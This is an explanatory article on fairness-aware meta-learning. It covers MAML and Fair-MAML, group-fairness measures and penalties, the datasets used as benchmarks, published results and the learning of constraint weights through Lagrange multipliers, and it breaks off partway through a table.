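# Fairness-aware meta-learning: shared models that stay accurate and group-fair after fine-tuning on very little data

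## What problem does fair meta-learning try to solve?

Fair meta-learning is a branch of machine learning for sets of related prediction problems, where most problems have plenty of data and a new one has very little. Meta-learning trains one shared model on the whole set, so that a few examples from the new problem are enough to adapt it. Fair meta-learning also requires the adapted model to treat groups such as men and women alike by a stated statistical measure. Research on it goes back to 2019 and is still active. For example, Shelke, Sneh and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection*, use it to detect stress in video and voice recordings of people who do not appear in the training data.

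Suppose a county wants a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It has only forty past cases with known outcomes, while other counties have thousands each. The model should be accurate for the county's own defendants, and its mistakes should not fall mainly on one racial group. In *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*, Slack, Friedler and Givental (2020) start from a similar case, a risk tool that a foundation released for judges anywhere in the United States. They worry that small demographic differences between places could remove any fairness such a tool had where it was developed.

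The county could train a model on its forty cases alone. But a small neural network has a couple of thousand adjustable weights, far more than forty cases can determine, so it will fit accidents of the sample. Fairness suffers even more than accuracy. If ten of the forty defendants belong to the smaller group, and four of those ten did not reoffend, the county has only four people from whom to judge how the model treats members of that group who do not reoffend. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fair Few-shot Learning with Auxiliary Sets* that the usual remedies penalise a measured disparity between groups, which a handful of samples measures poorly. Sometimes the sample contains nobody from one of the groups, so the disparity cannot be measured at all.

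The county could instead copy a neighbour's model. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) tested a similar approach by training income predictors on US census survey data from one state and applying them to the 49 others. Accuracy and the disparity between racial groups both rose or fell unpredictably. Even when the models were adjusted so that Black and white residents of the home state received positive predictions at the same rate, the rates could differ in other states.

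A third option, less bad than the others, is to pool everyone's data into one big model, but this loses some accuracy. In the same experiments, a single national model reached 81.7% accuracy, against 82.8% for separate state models. The gap was still about a point after both had gone through the fairness adjustment (79.2% against 80.2%). Local models do better when each place has enough data to train one. The county doesn't, so it needs a model trained mostly on data from other places, with its own data used only for the final adjustment.

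### Tasks and the two loops

In meta-learning, each county is a *task*, a prediction problem with its own data. The *support set* is the few labelled examples used to adapt the model to a task. The *query set* is other examples from the same task, used to evaluate the adapted model. For the county in the example, the forty old cases are the support set and future defendants are the query set.

Training imitates this situation on counties that have plenty of data. The procedure draws a small support set from one of these counties, adapts the model using only that set, and then checks the result on a query set from the same county. Adapting to one task is the *inner loop*. The *outer loop* uses the query results from many tasks to improve the shared model from which every adaptation starts. Researchers keep some tasks out of training and test on those.

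"K-shot" learning means adapting with K examples, but papers count K differently. The usual convention in classification, which Wang and colleagues follow, is K examples per class, so a 5-shot problem with two classes has ten labelled examples. Slack and colleagues count K examples in total, so their 5-shot problem has five. This twofold difference matters when the aim is to learn from very few examples. In *A Primal-Dual Subgradient Approach for Fair Meta Learning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) define K as the total in their text but use K per class in their formulas, which divide by 2K.

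### MAML

Most fair meta-learning methods build on MAML, an algorithm that does not account for fairness. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It applies to any model that learns by gradient descent, which means repeatedly making small changes to the model's weights in the direction that most reduces its error.

Write θ for the shared starting weights, and $L_{S_i}$ and $L_{Q_i}$ for the model's loss (its average error) on the support and query sets of task i. The inner loop takes one gradient step on the support set, with step size α:

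$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{S_i}(\theta)$$

The outer loop looks for the θ that makes the *adapted* weights good on the query sets:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i') = \min_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{S_i}(\theta)\big)$$

It moves towards that θ with steps of its own, of size β:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$$

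Each round of training takes a batch of counties and adapts a copy of the model to each one with one inner step on K cases. It then tests each copy on other cases from the same county and changes the shared starting point, θ, so that copies adapted from it would do better next time. Training discards the copies and keeps only θ, which a new county adapts with the same inner step. The method also allows several inner steps.

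The last formula asks for a derivative with respect to θ of a loss at θ′, which itself came out of a derivative. By the chain rule, each task contributes

$$\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_{S_i}(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$$

where I is the identity matrix and the second derivative ∇² describes how the inner step itself would change if θ moved a little. This is the gradient through a gradient for which MAML is known. It costs an extra backward pass through the network, and Finn and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that leaves it out.

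A toy example shows the effect of the extra term. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and two tasks, with losses ½θ² and ½·5(θ − 10)². The best weight is 0 for the first task and 10 for the second, whose loss is much steeper. Ordinary pooled training minimises the sum of the losses and settles at 8.3, close to the steep task's optimum. One inner step with α = 0.1 halves the distance to the optimum on the steep task but reduces it by only a tenth on the shallow one. MAML minimises the total loss after this step, so it starts from 6.1, further from the steep task's optimum. Its total loss is higher than the pooled model's before adaptation but lower after one step, at 24.6 against 29.9.

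These formulas don't include a sensitive attribute, the characteristic (such as race or sex) that defines the groups being compared. An error therefore counts the same regardless of which group it affects.

### Three measures of fairness

Training a model to be fair requires a numerical measure of fairness, and there are several candidates. Let Y be the true outcome, Ŷ the model's prediction and A the sensitive attribute, each with values 0 and 1. As in Slack and colleagues' work, a value of 1 for Y or Ŷ means the favourable outcome, here "low risk". The *true positive rate* is the share of truly low-risk people whom the model classifies as low risk. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who reoffend whom the model classifies as low risk.

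*Demographic parity* requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

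*Equal opportunity* compares only the true positive rates, which are the rates for cases with y = 1. The *fairness gap* is the difference between groups in whichever rate the measure compares, and a gap of zero means parity.

Here are invented counts for two groups of defendants:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Did not reoffend (truly low risk) | 40 | 60 |
| – of these, model says low risk | 32 | 48 |
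| Reoffended | 60 | 40 |
| – of these, model says low risk | 12 | 8 |
| All whom the model calls low risk | 44 | 56 |

The true positive rate is 80% in both groups (32/40 in group 0 and 48/60 in group 1), so the model satisfies equal opportunity. The false positive rate is 20% in both (12/60 and 8/40), so it also satisfies equalized odds. It correctly classifies 80 of the 100 people in each group. However, it fails demographic parity because 44% of group 0 and 56% of group 1 get the favourable prediction, a gap of 12 points. Slack and colleagues express such results as ratios, where 1 is parity. Here the ratio is 44/56, or 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold of the 80% rule, which their field often borrows from US hiring guidelines.

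The gap comes from the *base rates*, the share of each group whose true label is positive, which are 40% and 60%. In any group with base rate p,

$$P(\hat Y = 1) = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If those two rates are the same in both groups, subtracting gives

$$\text{gap} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,(p_1 - p_0) = 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$$

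This gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case the model is useless, because it calls harmless and dangerous defendants low risk equally often. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, reports the same result in general form and credits it to Barocas and colleagues. Improving the model widens the gap. A perfect predictor has TPR = 1 and FPR = 0, so its gap is the full 20 points.

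Giving 50 people in each group the favourable prediction forces parity on the perfect predictor. Ten members of group 1 who will not reoffend then lose the favourable prediction, and ten members of group 0 who will reoffend gain it. Group 1 now has a true positive rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 0%, while group 0 has rates of 100% and 17%.

Equal opportunity, the weaker measure, can hold together with demographic parity. If both true positive rates stay at 80% but the model labels 24 reoffenders in group 0 low risk instead of 12, then 56 people in each group get the favourable prediction and both measures hold. However, the false positive rate in group 0 doubles to 40%, and accuracy there drops from 80% to 68%.

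Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out the perfect predictor, which can greatly reduce accuracy. They add that it does not guarantee fairness, since a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Both objections assume that the labels are correct. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, arrest records overstate the difference in base rates, and a model that predicts those records perfectly reproduces the bias. Equalized odds does not correct this. The choice of measure therefore depends on the application. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds demographic parity suitable for hiring and admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

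Chouldechova's own result concerns a further measure that the table also violates. Of the people whom the model calls low risk, 32/44 or 73% really are low risk in group 0, and 48/56 or 86% in group 1. A judge who reads "low risk" should trust it less for group 0. *Predictive parity* requires these shares, the positive predictive values (PPV), to be equal. They are tied to the other rates by simple counting:

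$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

If group 0 has the same PPV as group 1 and its true positive rate stays at 80%, its false positive rate must be 9%. Group 1's false positive rate stays at 20%, so equalized odds no longer holds.

ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups. In data on 6,150 defendants, Chouldechova reports that 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a rating that meant the same thing for both groups had to produce different error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for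 scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a score means the same probability in both groups, and the groups have equal average scores both among people who have the predicted outcome and among people who don't. Then either prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. If these conditions hold only approximately, the data must still come close to one of those two cases.

A fair meta-learning method therefore needs a fairness measure before training starts. Shelke and colleagues choose equalized odds because false alarms and missed cases both do harm in stress detection. Equalized odds can itself be calculated in different ways. Shelke and colleagues average the gaps between groups in true and false positive rate, whereas Wang and colleagues add them, so a model with gaps of 10 percentage points in each would get 0.10 by the first formula and 0.20 by the second. Wang and colleagues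 also compare the groups' average scores, while the table above compares final yes-or-no decisions.

### K-shot fairness

*Fair Meta-Learning* (Slack, Friedler and Givental, 2019), a short early paper, proposes the underlying idea that there are starting weights from which a few gradient steps on very little data produce a model that is both fair and accurate. In a longer paper, the same researchers call this goal *K-shot fairness*. It means using K training examples from a new task to quickly produce a model that is accurate and fair on that task, and being able to tune the model with the same K examples to different balances between accuracy and fairness.

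The balance between accuracy and fairness is adjustable because the two often conflict, and one county may accept more errors than another in exchange for a smaller gap between groups. Fair-MAML adds a fairness penalty with an adjustable weight γ to the losses in MAML. Setting γ = 0 gives plain MAML.

This definition of K-shot fairness is loose. It doesn't specify how small the gap between groups must be to count as fair, and it includes no guarantee for people outside the K examples. A method can therefore achieve K-shot fairness to a greater or lesser degree, which has to be measured by experiment.

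### Three datasets cut into tasks

An experiment needs dozens of related tasks, and the public datasets that fairness researchers like to use come as single tables. The solution has been to cut the tables up. Slack and colleagues did this with a table of US communities, one task per state. Zhao and colleagues kept that idea, added two more datasets, and fixed the division that Wang and colleagues used again in 2023:

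| Dataset | Rows | Tasks | Label to predict | Sensitive attribute | Tasks for training / validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | 34, by country | Income above 50,000 dollars | Sex | 22 / 6 / 6 |
| Communities and Crime | 2,216 communities | 46, by US state | Violent crime rate in the top half for the state | Whether African Americans are the largest or second-largest group | 30 / 8 / 8 |
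| Bank Marketing | 41,188 clients | 50, by month and weekday | Client took out a term deposit | Married or not | 40 / 5 / 5 |

All three datasets have flaws as benchmarks, and the names of their tasks can mislead. Ding and colleagues traced Adult to a 1994 survey of US households, and its only country column is "native-country". A task called "Mexico" would therefore contain US residents of Mexican origin and would not measure incomes in Mexico. The rows in Communities and Crime are places, not individual defendants, so a fairness gap there is a difference between kinds of community. Its label is relative to the state, so about half of the communities in every task are positive, however violent the state is. The two racial categories of community can still have very different base rates within a state. Bank Marketing is the furthest from the county's problem because its tasks are the same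 bank's clients on different dates.

States in the Communities and Crime dataset contain between 1 and 278 communities, and a state with only one cannot supply both a support set and a query set. Slack and colleagues kept the 30 states with at least 20 communities, trained on 25 of them and held out 5. In each held-out state, they adapted the model on 10 randomly chosen communities and evaluated it on the rest, which could be as few as 10.

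## How is a fairness penalty built into meta-learning?

Fair-MAML, by Slack and colleagues, replaces the task loss L with L + γR wherever MAML uses L. The *fairness penalty* R grows when the model violates the chosen fairness measure, and γ is the penalty's weight.

### The penalty in both loops

For each task i, the inner loop takes one step on the support set that reduces loss and penalty together:

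$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \big[L_{S_i}(\theta) + \gamma R_{S_i}(\theta)\big]$$

The outer loop then adds up both terms at the adapted weights, on K new examples from each task, and changes the shared weights to reduce the total:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \big[L_{Q_i}(\theta_i') + \gamma R_{Q_i}(\theta_i')\big]$$

After training, a new county repeats the inner step on its own K cases, so it needs to know each defendant's group as well as the outcome.

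It matters in which loop the penalty appears. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, with loss ½(θ − 10)² and penalty R = θ. Accuracy alone favours a weight of 10, and smaller weights are fairer. With γ = 2, the combined objective is lowest at 8. The table gives the starting weight that training would find, and where one inner step with α = 0.1 takes it:

| Where the penalty appears | Starting weight | Adapted weight |
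|---|---|---|
| Both loops | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Outer loop only | 7.78 | 8.00 |
| Inner loop only | 10.22 | 10.00 |

If the penalty is only in the inner loop, training finds a starting weight that exactly offsets it, and the adapted model is no fairer than one trained without a penalty. When many tasks have penalties that push the weight in different directions, no single starting weight can offset them all, so some of the effect should remain. Training with the penalty only in the outer loop reaches the compromise. The inner penalty is still useful because it lets a county choose its own balance. For example, a county that starts from 8 and fine-tunes with γ = 4 ends at 7.8.

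### Why the penalty must be cheap

Write F for L + γR. By the same chain rule as in MAML, each task contributes this to the outer gradient:

$$\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 F_{S_i}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla F_{Q_i}(\theta_i'), \qquad \nabla^2 F_{S_i} = \nabla^2 L_{S_i} + \gamma \nabla^2 R_{S_i}$$

So training needs the gradient of the penalty on both sets, and its second derivatives on the support set. For a network with 2,500 weights, the matrix of second derivatives has 6.25 million entries, so software avoids building it. Instead, it calculates the vector v = ∇F_Q(θ′), then takes the gradient of the single number ∇F_S(θ)·v, treating v as fixed. The result is the *Hessian-vector product* ∇²F_S(θ)v, which MAML computes in its extra backward pass.

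This happens for every task in every batch. Slack and colleagues ran 2,000 outer updates on batches of eight states in their experiment on US communities, which makes 16,000 adapted models. Their synthetic experiment required 160,000. Some fairness methods train a second network to predict a person's group from the model's output, and in meta-learning that training would have to run inside every adaptation. Slack and colleagues therefore wanted penalties that take almost no time to compute.

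The penalty must also be smooth. A fairness gap computed from yes-or-no decisions doesn't change when the weights change slightly, unless someone's score crosses the decision threshold, which makes the gap jump. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. The usual solution is to replace each decision with the model's predicted probability of the positive class.

When Finn and colleagues left out the second derivatives in plain MAML, network computation became about a third faster and accuracy hardly changed. On small photographs, with five classes and one example of each, accuracy was 48.1% instead of 48.7%. Slack and colleagues left a version of Fair-MAML without second derivatives to future work. Researchers are still trying to make the full calculation more efficient. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025), for example, reorganises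 how vectors are multiplied by second-derivative matrices so that training scales better.

### What Fair-MAML penalises

Fair-MAML comes with two penalties, one for demographic parity and one for equal opportunity. Let A = 0 denote the protected group, such as Black defendants, and let p_i be the model's probability that person i gets the favourable label. If the data contain n₀ members of the protected group, of whom n₀₁ truly have the favourable label, the penalties are

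$$R_{\text{dp}} = 1 - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{A_i = 0} p_i$$

$$R_{\text{eo}} = 1 - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0,\, Y = 1) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{n_{01}}\sum_{A_i = 0,\; Y_i = 1} p_i$$

Both are simple averages of numbers that the network has already produced. But neither formula includes the other group, so neither measures a gap. For demographic parity, the result looks like this:

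| Favourable predictions, protected group | Favourable predictions, other group | Fairness gap | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 0.6 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | 0.4 |
| 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0.1 |

Parity is perfect when both groups' rates are 60%, but the penalty is still 0.4. The penalty falls further if the protected group's rate rises to 90%, even though the gap is then larger than it was at the start. It also falls from 0.6 to 0.4 if both groups' rates rise by 20 points, which leaves the gap unchanged. Only the ordinary loss keeps the protected group's rate from rising to 100%, so the outcome depends on γ.

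A short calculation shows how large is too large. Fair-MAML's loss is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log(probability given to the true label). Take a member of the protected group whose true label is unfavourable. With K examples in total, this person adds −(1/K) log(1 − p) to the loss and −(γ/n₀)p to the weighted penalty. If the model could set p freely for each person, and γ is above n₀/K, the sum would be lowest at

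$$p = 1 - \frac{n_0}{\gamma K}$$

If half of the examples belong to the protected group, this is 50% at γ = 1 and 87.5% at γ = 4. Any γ above 1 would then favour a positive prediction for everyone in the protected group, whatever their labels. Slack and colleagues tried values from 0 to 4.

A real network shares its weights between people and can't set each probability separately, so it may stay far from this optimum. The researchers give only one pair of figures in their text for Fair-MAML with this penalty, and it shows no overshoot. With γ = 5, on one US state held out of training, the protected group's rate was 0.87 times the other group's, at 69% accuracy. Still, nothing in the method makes it stop at parity. A user has to try several values of γ and measure the gap separately, which is difficult with only a few local examples.

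The equal-opportunity penalty behaves differently because it covers only people whose true label is favourable. The ordinary loss already raises their predicted probability of that label, so the penalty amounts to extra weight on these examples. This may be why Slack and colleagues found that it needed a larger γ, which they varied from 0 to 40. The penalty can also increase false positives, because a network that can't tell the group's low-risk members from its high-risk members will raise the probability for both.

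Slack and colleagues chose one-sided penalties because a model can close a gap by treating the better-off group worse, which they wanted to avoid. They call this choice a "value assumption". In their example, they would rather classify fewer Black defendants as high risk than classify more of the other defendants as high risk. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't require ignoring the other group. A penalty on the protected group's shortfall, with the other group's rate treated as a fixed target, would also only raise the protected group's rate, and it would stop at parity.

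The one-sided penalties do have a practical advantage when data are scarce, because they work even if every example comes from the protected group and there is no gap between groups to measure.

### Penalties that compare the groups

Fair-MAML accepts any smooth penalty, and several alternatives do measure how far predictions depend on the group. The best known comes from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, who wanted linear classifiers to satisfy the 80% rule. They could not optimise the rule directly, because it stays flat while nobody crosses the decision boundary, the line where the classifier switches from no to yes. They replaced it with the *decision boundary covariance*. For N people with sensitive attribute s_i and average attribute s̄, it is

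$$\text{DBC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - \bar s)\, d_\theta(x_i)$$

where d is a person's signed distance from the boundary, positive on the favourable side. For a linear classifier, this is easy to optimise. Training minimises the loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c, and a smaller c means a stricter limit.

Suppose there are eight defendants, four in each group. In group 1 their distances are 1, −1, −1 and −1, so one of the four gets the favourable prediction. In group 0 the distances are 1, 1, 1 and −2, so three of four do. The average attribute is 0.5, and the covariance is

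$$\frac{0.5 \times (-2) - 0.5 \times 1}{8} = -0.19$$

The negative sign means that group 1 lies further towards the unfavourable side on average. With two groups, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times group 1's average distance minus the other group's, where q is the share of people in group 1. Here the covariance is 0.25 × (−0.5 − 0.25), which is again −0.19.

However, the covariance can be zero even when acceptance rates differ, because it compares average distances. If the one accepted member of group 1 moves from distance 1 to distance 4, nobody's prediction changes, and the acceptance rates are still 25% and 75%. But both groups now have an average distance of 0.25, so the covariance is zero and a penalty on it would treat this classifier as perfectly fair.

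The covariance can also be large when two groups have equal acceptance rates, if the accepted members of one group are much further from the boundary. Zafar and colleagues state that parity makes the covariance approximately zero in a large enough sample, but this holds only if the groups' average distances also match.

Such outliers occur in practice. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that 7.6% of the points in Adult, 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in Bank Marketing lay unusually far from the boundary, almost all on the positive side. They recommend replacing the distance d with σ(wd), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and w sets its steepness. For the eight defendants with the outlier, the difference between group averages of σ(wd) is 13 points at w = 1 and 49 points at w = 5, compared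 with a true gap of 50. If w is very large, the gradients almost vanish and training becomes difficult. In tests on the same three datasets, this bounded version generally produced fairer and more stable classifiers than the plain covariance. Fair-MAML's penalties already average probabilities, so a single extreme point can't dominate them.

#### Covariance in few-shot image classification

*Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) brought the covariance into meta-learning by limiting it in the inner step, while the outer loop minimises only the query loss. This is the inner-only arrangement from the one-weight example, in which training can shift the starting point to offset the penalty. The models had to sort handwritten characters from Omniglot or photographs from mini-ImageNet into five classes after one or five examples of each class.

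| | MAML: accuracy | MAML: covariance | With limit: accuracy | With limit: covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 1 example per class | 98.1% | 0.39 | 89.4% | 0.18 |
| Omniglot, 5 examples per class | 98.1% | 0.59 | 92.2% | 0.19 |
| mini-ImageNet, 1 example per class | 44.2% | 0.91 | 35.5% | 0.61 |
| mini-ImageNet, 5 examples per class | 61.1% | 0.89 | 54.5% | 0.58 |

The covariance fell in every case, but accuracy also fell by 6 to 9 points. The loss of accuracy was smaller for Matching Networks, a method that classifies an image by comparing it with the labelled examples. On Omniglot with one example per class, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 96.5%, while the covariance fell from 0.45 to 0.14.

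These results are weak evidence about fairness between people. The images have no natural sensitive attribute, so the researchers assigned one at random, with a different probability for each class. A neural network also has no simple formula for the distance to its decision boundary, so they used its highest class probability instead. That probability measures the network's confidence in whichever class it predicts. Limiting its covariance with the group makes average confidence similar across groups, but the groups can still receive very different predictions.

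The comparison has two further problems. Only the ordinary versions received the sensitive attribute as an input, so removing it may account for part of the improvement. Also, the covariance between an attribute of 0 or 1 and a probability can't exceed 0.25, but the reported values go up to 0.91. They must therefore be on some other scale and can only be compared with each other.

#### Difference in means for regression

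If the model predicts a number, such as next week's crime count, there are no acceptance rates to compare. Zhao and Chen (2020), in *Unfairness Discovery and Prevention For Few-Shot Regression*, penalise the difference between the groups' average predictions instead:

$$\text{MD} = \left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{s_i = 1} f_\theta(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{s_i = 0} f_\theta(x_i)\right|$$

If a model predicts an average of 12 crimes a week in mostly Black areas and 7 elsewhere, the mean difference is 5. This measure ignores how predictions spread around the average. If the predictions are 5 and 5 in one group and 0 and 10 in the other, the mean difference is zero, but a city that sends extra patrols wherever the prediction exceeds 8 would send them only to the second group.

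Zhao and Chen also put the fairness term only in the inner loop. They write it as a constraint, MD ≤ c, and then add λ(MD − c) to the loss with the same λ for every task. The image study does the same with the covariance. Because c is constant, it doesn't affect the gradient, so with a fixed λ the method is an ordinary penalty with weight λ and keeps pushing the gap down even after the gap falls below c. For the limit to work as intended, λ has to change during training, as it does in methods that learn the penalty weight.

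Zhao and Chen tested the method on 12,000 synthetic tasks and on Chicago crime data, which they divided into 801 tasks by community, each with 52 weekly records. They adapted the model to new tasks with 5, 10 or 20 examples. On the Chicago data, the fair version reduced the mean difference and brought the ratio between the groups' average predictions above 0.8, but its prediction error was slightly higher. Plain MAML did not control the disparity. The sensitive attribute was whether more than 70% of residents were Black, which would hardly change from week to week, so it is unclear how a single community's records could include both groups, as the mean difference requires.

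#### Gaps in average probability

A more recent penalty applies the comparison of averages to error rates. For their stress detector, FairM2S, Shelke and colleagues calculate the model's average predicted probability of stress for stressed men, stressed women, unstressed men and unstressed women. The penalty grows with the gap between men's and women's averages among stressed people and among unstressed people. It is a smooth version of equalized odds and equals zero when men's and women's averages match within each class. Calculating it requires examples from all four groups, but their support sets contain at most ten people. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) proposes one of many other group-fairness penalties, designed for neural networks on tables and images.

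### The 2019 experiments

Slack and colleagues first tested Fair-MAML on artificial points in a plane. In each training task, a random line through the origin separated positive points from negative ones, and the sensitive attribute correlated with the label to a varying degree. They generated 100 such tasks and trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using five examples per task and an inner step size of 0.3. They compared it with a network of the same design, pretrained on the same tasks with the same penalty but without meta-learning.

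The test task was harder than the training tasks. The positive and negative points overlapped, so no straight line could separate them, and the models had only five positive examples to adapt to, all from the protected group. This imitates a county whose only usable records are of a few Black defendants labelled low risk. Predicting "positive" everywhere would fit those five examples perfectly. Fair-MAML still drew a sensible boundary in the examples shown. The pretrained network usually failed, except when the five points happened to resemble its training data.

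This is stronger evidence for meta-learning than for the penalty. When all five fine-tuning examples are positives from the protected group, the loss and the penalty both raise the same probabilities, so the inner step involves no tradeoff between them. Any correct predictions the adapted model makes for negative points or the other group must come from the shared starting weights. The results are also only plots of decision boundaries, without average accuracies or fairness gaps.

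The experiment on Communities and Crime used the 25 training states, 5 held-out states and 10 adaptation communities per state described earlier. Fair-MAML took one inner step of size 0.01. Slack and colleagues trained a separate model for each value of γ (0 to 4 in steps of 1 for demographic parity, 0 to 40 in steps of 10 for equal opportunity) and averaged three runs. The penalties raise the rate of positive predictions in the protected communities, so they help those communities only if a positive prediction means low crime.

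The researchers compared Fair-MAML with two baselines. The first was a pretrained network with the same design, data and penalty, fine-tuned using the best of four step sizes. The second was LAFTR, an encoder that transforms the data so that a second network has trouble identifying the group. For each new state, a new classifier is then trained on the encoded data.

Fair-MAML had the best balance of accuracy and fairness on both measures, and at low values of γ it was also more accurate than the other two methods. LAFTR gave no useful results with 10 communities, however long it was trained, and needed 30 communities and 100 passes over them for reasonable results. With 50 communities and 100 passes, it matched Fair-MAML overall, doing better on equal opportunity and worse on demographic parity. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that LAFTR was not designed for so little data, since its classifier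 is trained from scratch in each state. The pretrained network is therefore the more informative comparison, and Fair-MAML's better results suggest that meta-learning helps beyond the effect of the penalty.

How much it adds is harder to say, because the researchers present the comparison as charts. Their text gives figures for only two Fair-MAML models, each tested on a single state, in an experiment with Fairness Warnings, their tool for predicting when a change in the data will make a model unfair. One is the demographic-parity model with the ratio of 0.87. The other, an equal-opportunity model with γ = 30, reached 64% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing, since about half of the communities in each state are positive. The ratio between the groups' true positive rates was 0.63, which is far from parity. The researchers also don't report how the shared model performed before its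 one small fine-tuning step, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the ten local communities contributed.

Five held-out states are also few by current standards. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 test tasks from US census survey data, combining five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight states. Slack and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume many related tasks are available for training and did not test what happens with only a few.

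Later results for Fair-MAML are less favourable. In 2025, Shelke and colleagues reran it on three sets of stress recordings, with 128, 53 and 101 participants. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates between men and women after adaptation to five examples per class:

| | SAVSD (128 people) | StressID (53 people) | AVD (101 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.204 | 0.158 | 0.180 |
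| Fair-MAML | 0.223 | 0.183 | 0.260 |
| Fair-MAML with covariance penalty | 0.314 | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| FairM2S | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.100 |

Fair-MAML's average gap was larger than plain MAML's on all three datasets, and also with one or three examples per class. One would expect this from a penalty that can overshoot, but the evidence is weak. The results varied widely between the five runs of each method, often by more than the difference between MAML and Fair-MAML. Shelke and colleagues also tried γ only up to 1, far below the values that Slack and colleagues used for equal opportunity. A weak penalty could explain why Fair-MAML failed to improve on MAML, though not why it did worse. FairM2S had smaller gaps than MAML in eight of nine comparisons, but it also makes other changes to the outer loop, so the improvement can't be attributed to its equalized-odds penalty alone. In the ninth comparison,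 with three examples per class on SAVSD, its gap was 0.429, the largest of any method in the study.

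## Can the strength of the fairness constraint be learned as well?

Fair-MAML's formulas allow each task its own penalty weight γ, but in their experiments Slack and colleagues gave every task the same γ and compared several values, a procedure called *grid search*. Shelke and colleagues still chose γ this way in 2025.

A single γ is too strong for some tasks and too weak for others, because tasks differ in how unfair their data are. Suppose a model has one weight θ, and its fairness gap is |θ| percentage points. The loss is ½(θ − 3)² in county A and ½(θ − 10)² in county B, and both counties want a gap of at most 2 points. Adding the penalty γ|θ| to the loss gives these results:

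| γ | Gap in county A | Gap in county B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |

County A needs γ = 1 and county B needs γ = 8. If both use 8, county A's gap disappears but its loss rises to 4.5, when a loss of 0.5 would have been enough to meet the limit. Nobody knows the right values in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper in favour of constraints, that a penalty weight sets how much extra loss is accepted for a given reduction in the gap, not the size of the gap itself. A weight that works for one task may therefore fail on another.

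### A constraint and its price

The alternative is to state the limit and let training find the weight. For one task, write f(θ) for the loss and g(θ) for the fairness gap minus c, the largest gap allowed. The problem is then

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta) \le 0$$

A model violates the constraint if g is positive and has slack if g is negative. The *Lagrangian* combines loss and constraint in one formula, using a number μ ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

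$$L(\theta, \mu) = f(\theta) + \mu\, g(\theta)$$

With μ fixed, this is an ordinary penalty with weight μ. Here, though, training adjusts θ to minimize L and μ to maximize it. If a model violates the constraint, raising μ increases L without limit, so the best θ must satisfy the constraint. If there is slack, the best μ is zero and L equals the loss.

The multiplier works like a price on the gap. It rises while the model violates the constraint and falls while there is slack:

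$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\, g(\theta)\big)$$

where η is a step size. Here are two updates for the two counties, with c = 2, η = 0.5 and a shared starting multiplier of 4. Before each update, the model moves to the best weight at the current multiplier.

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at μ = 4 | 0 | 6 |
| g | −2 | 4 |
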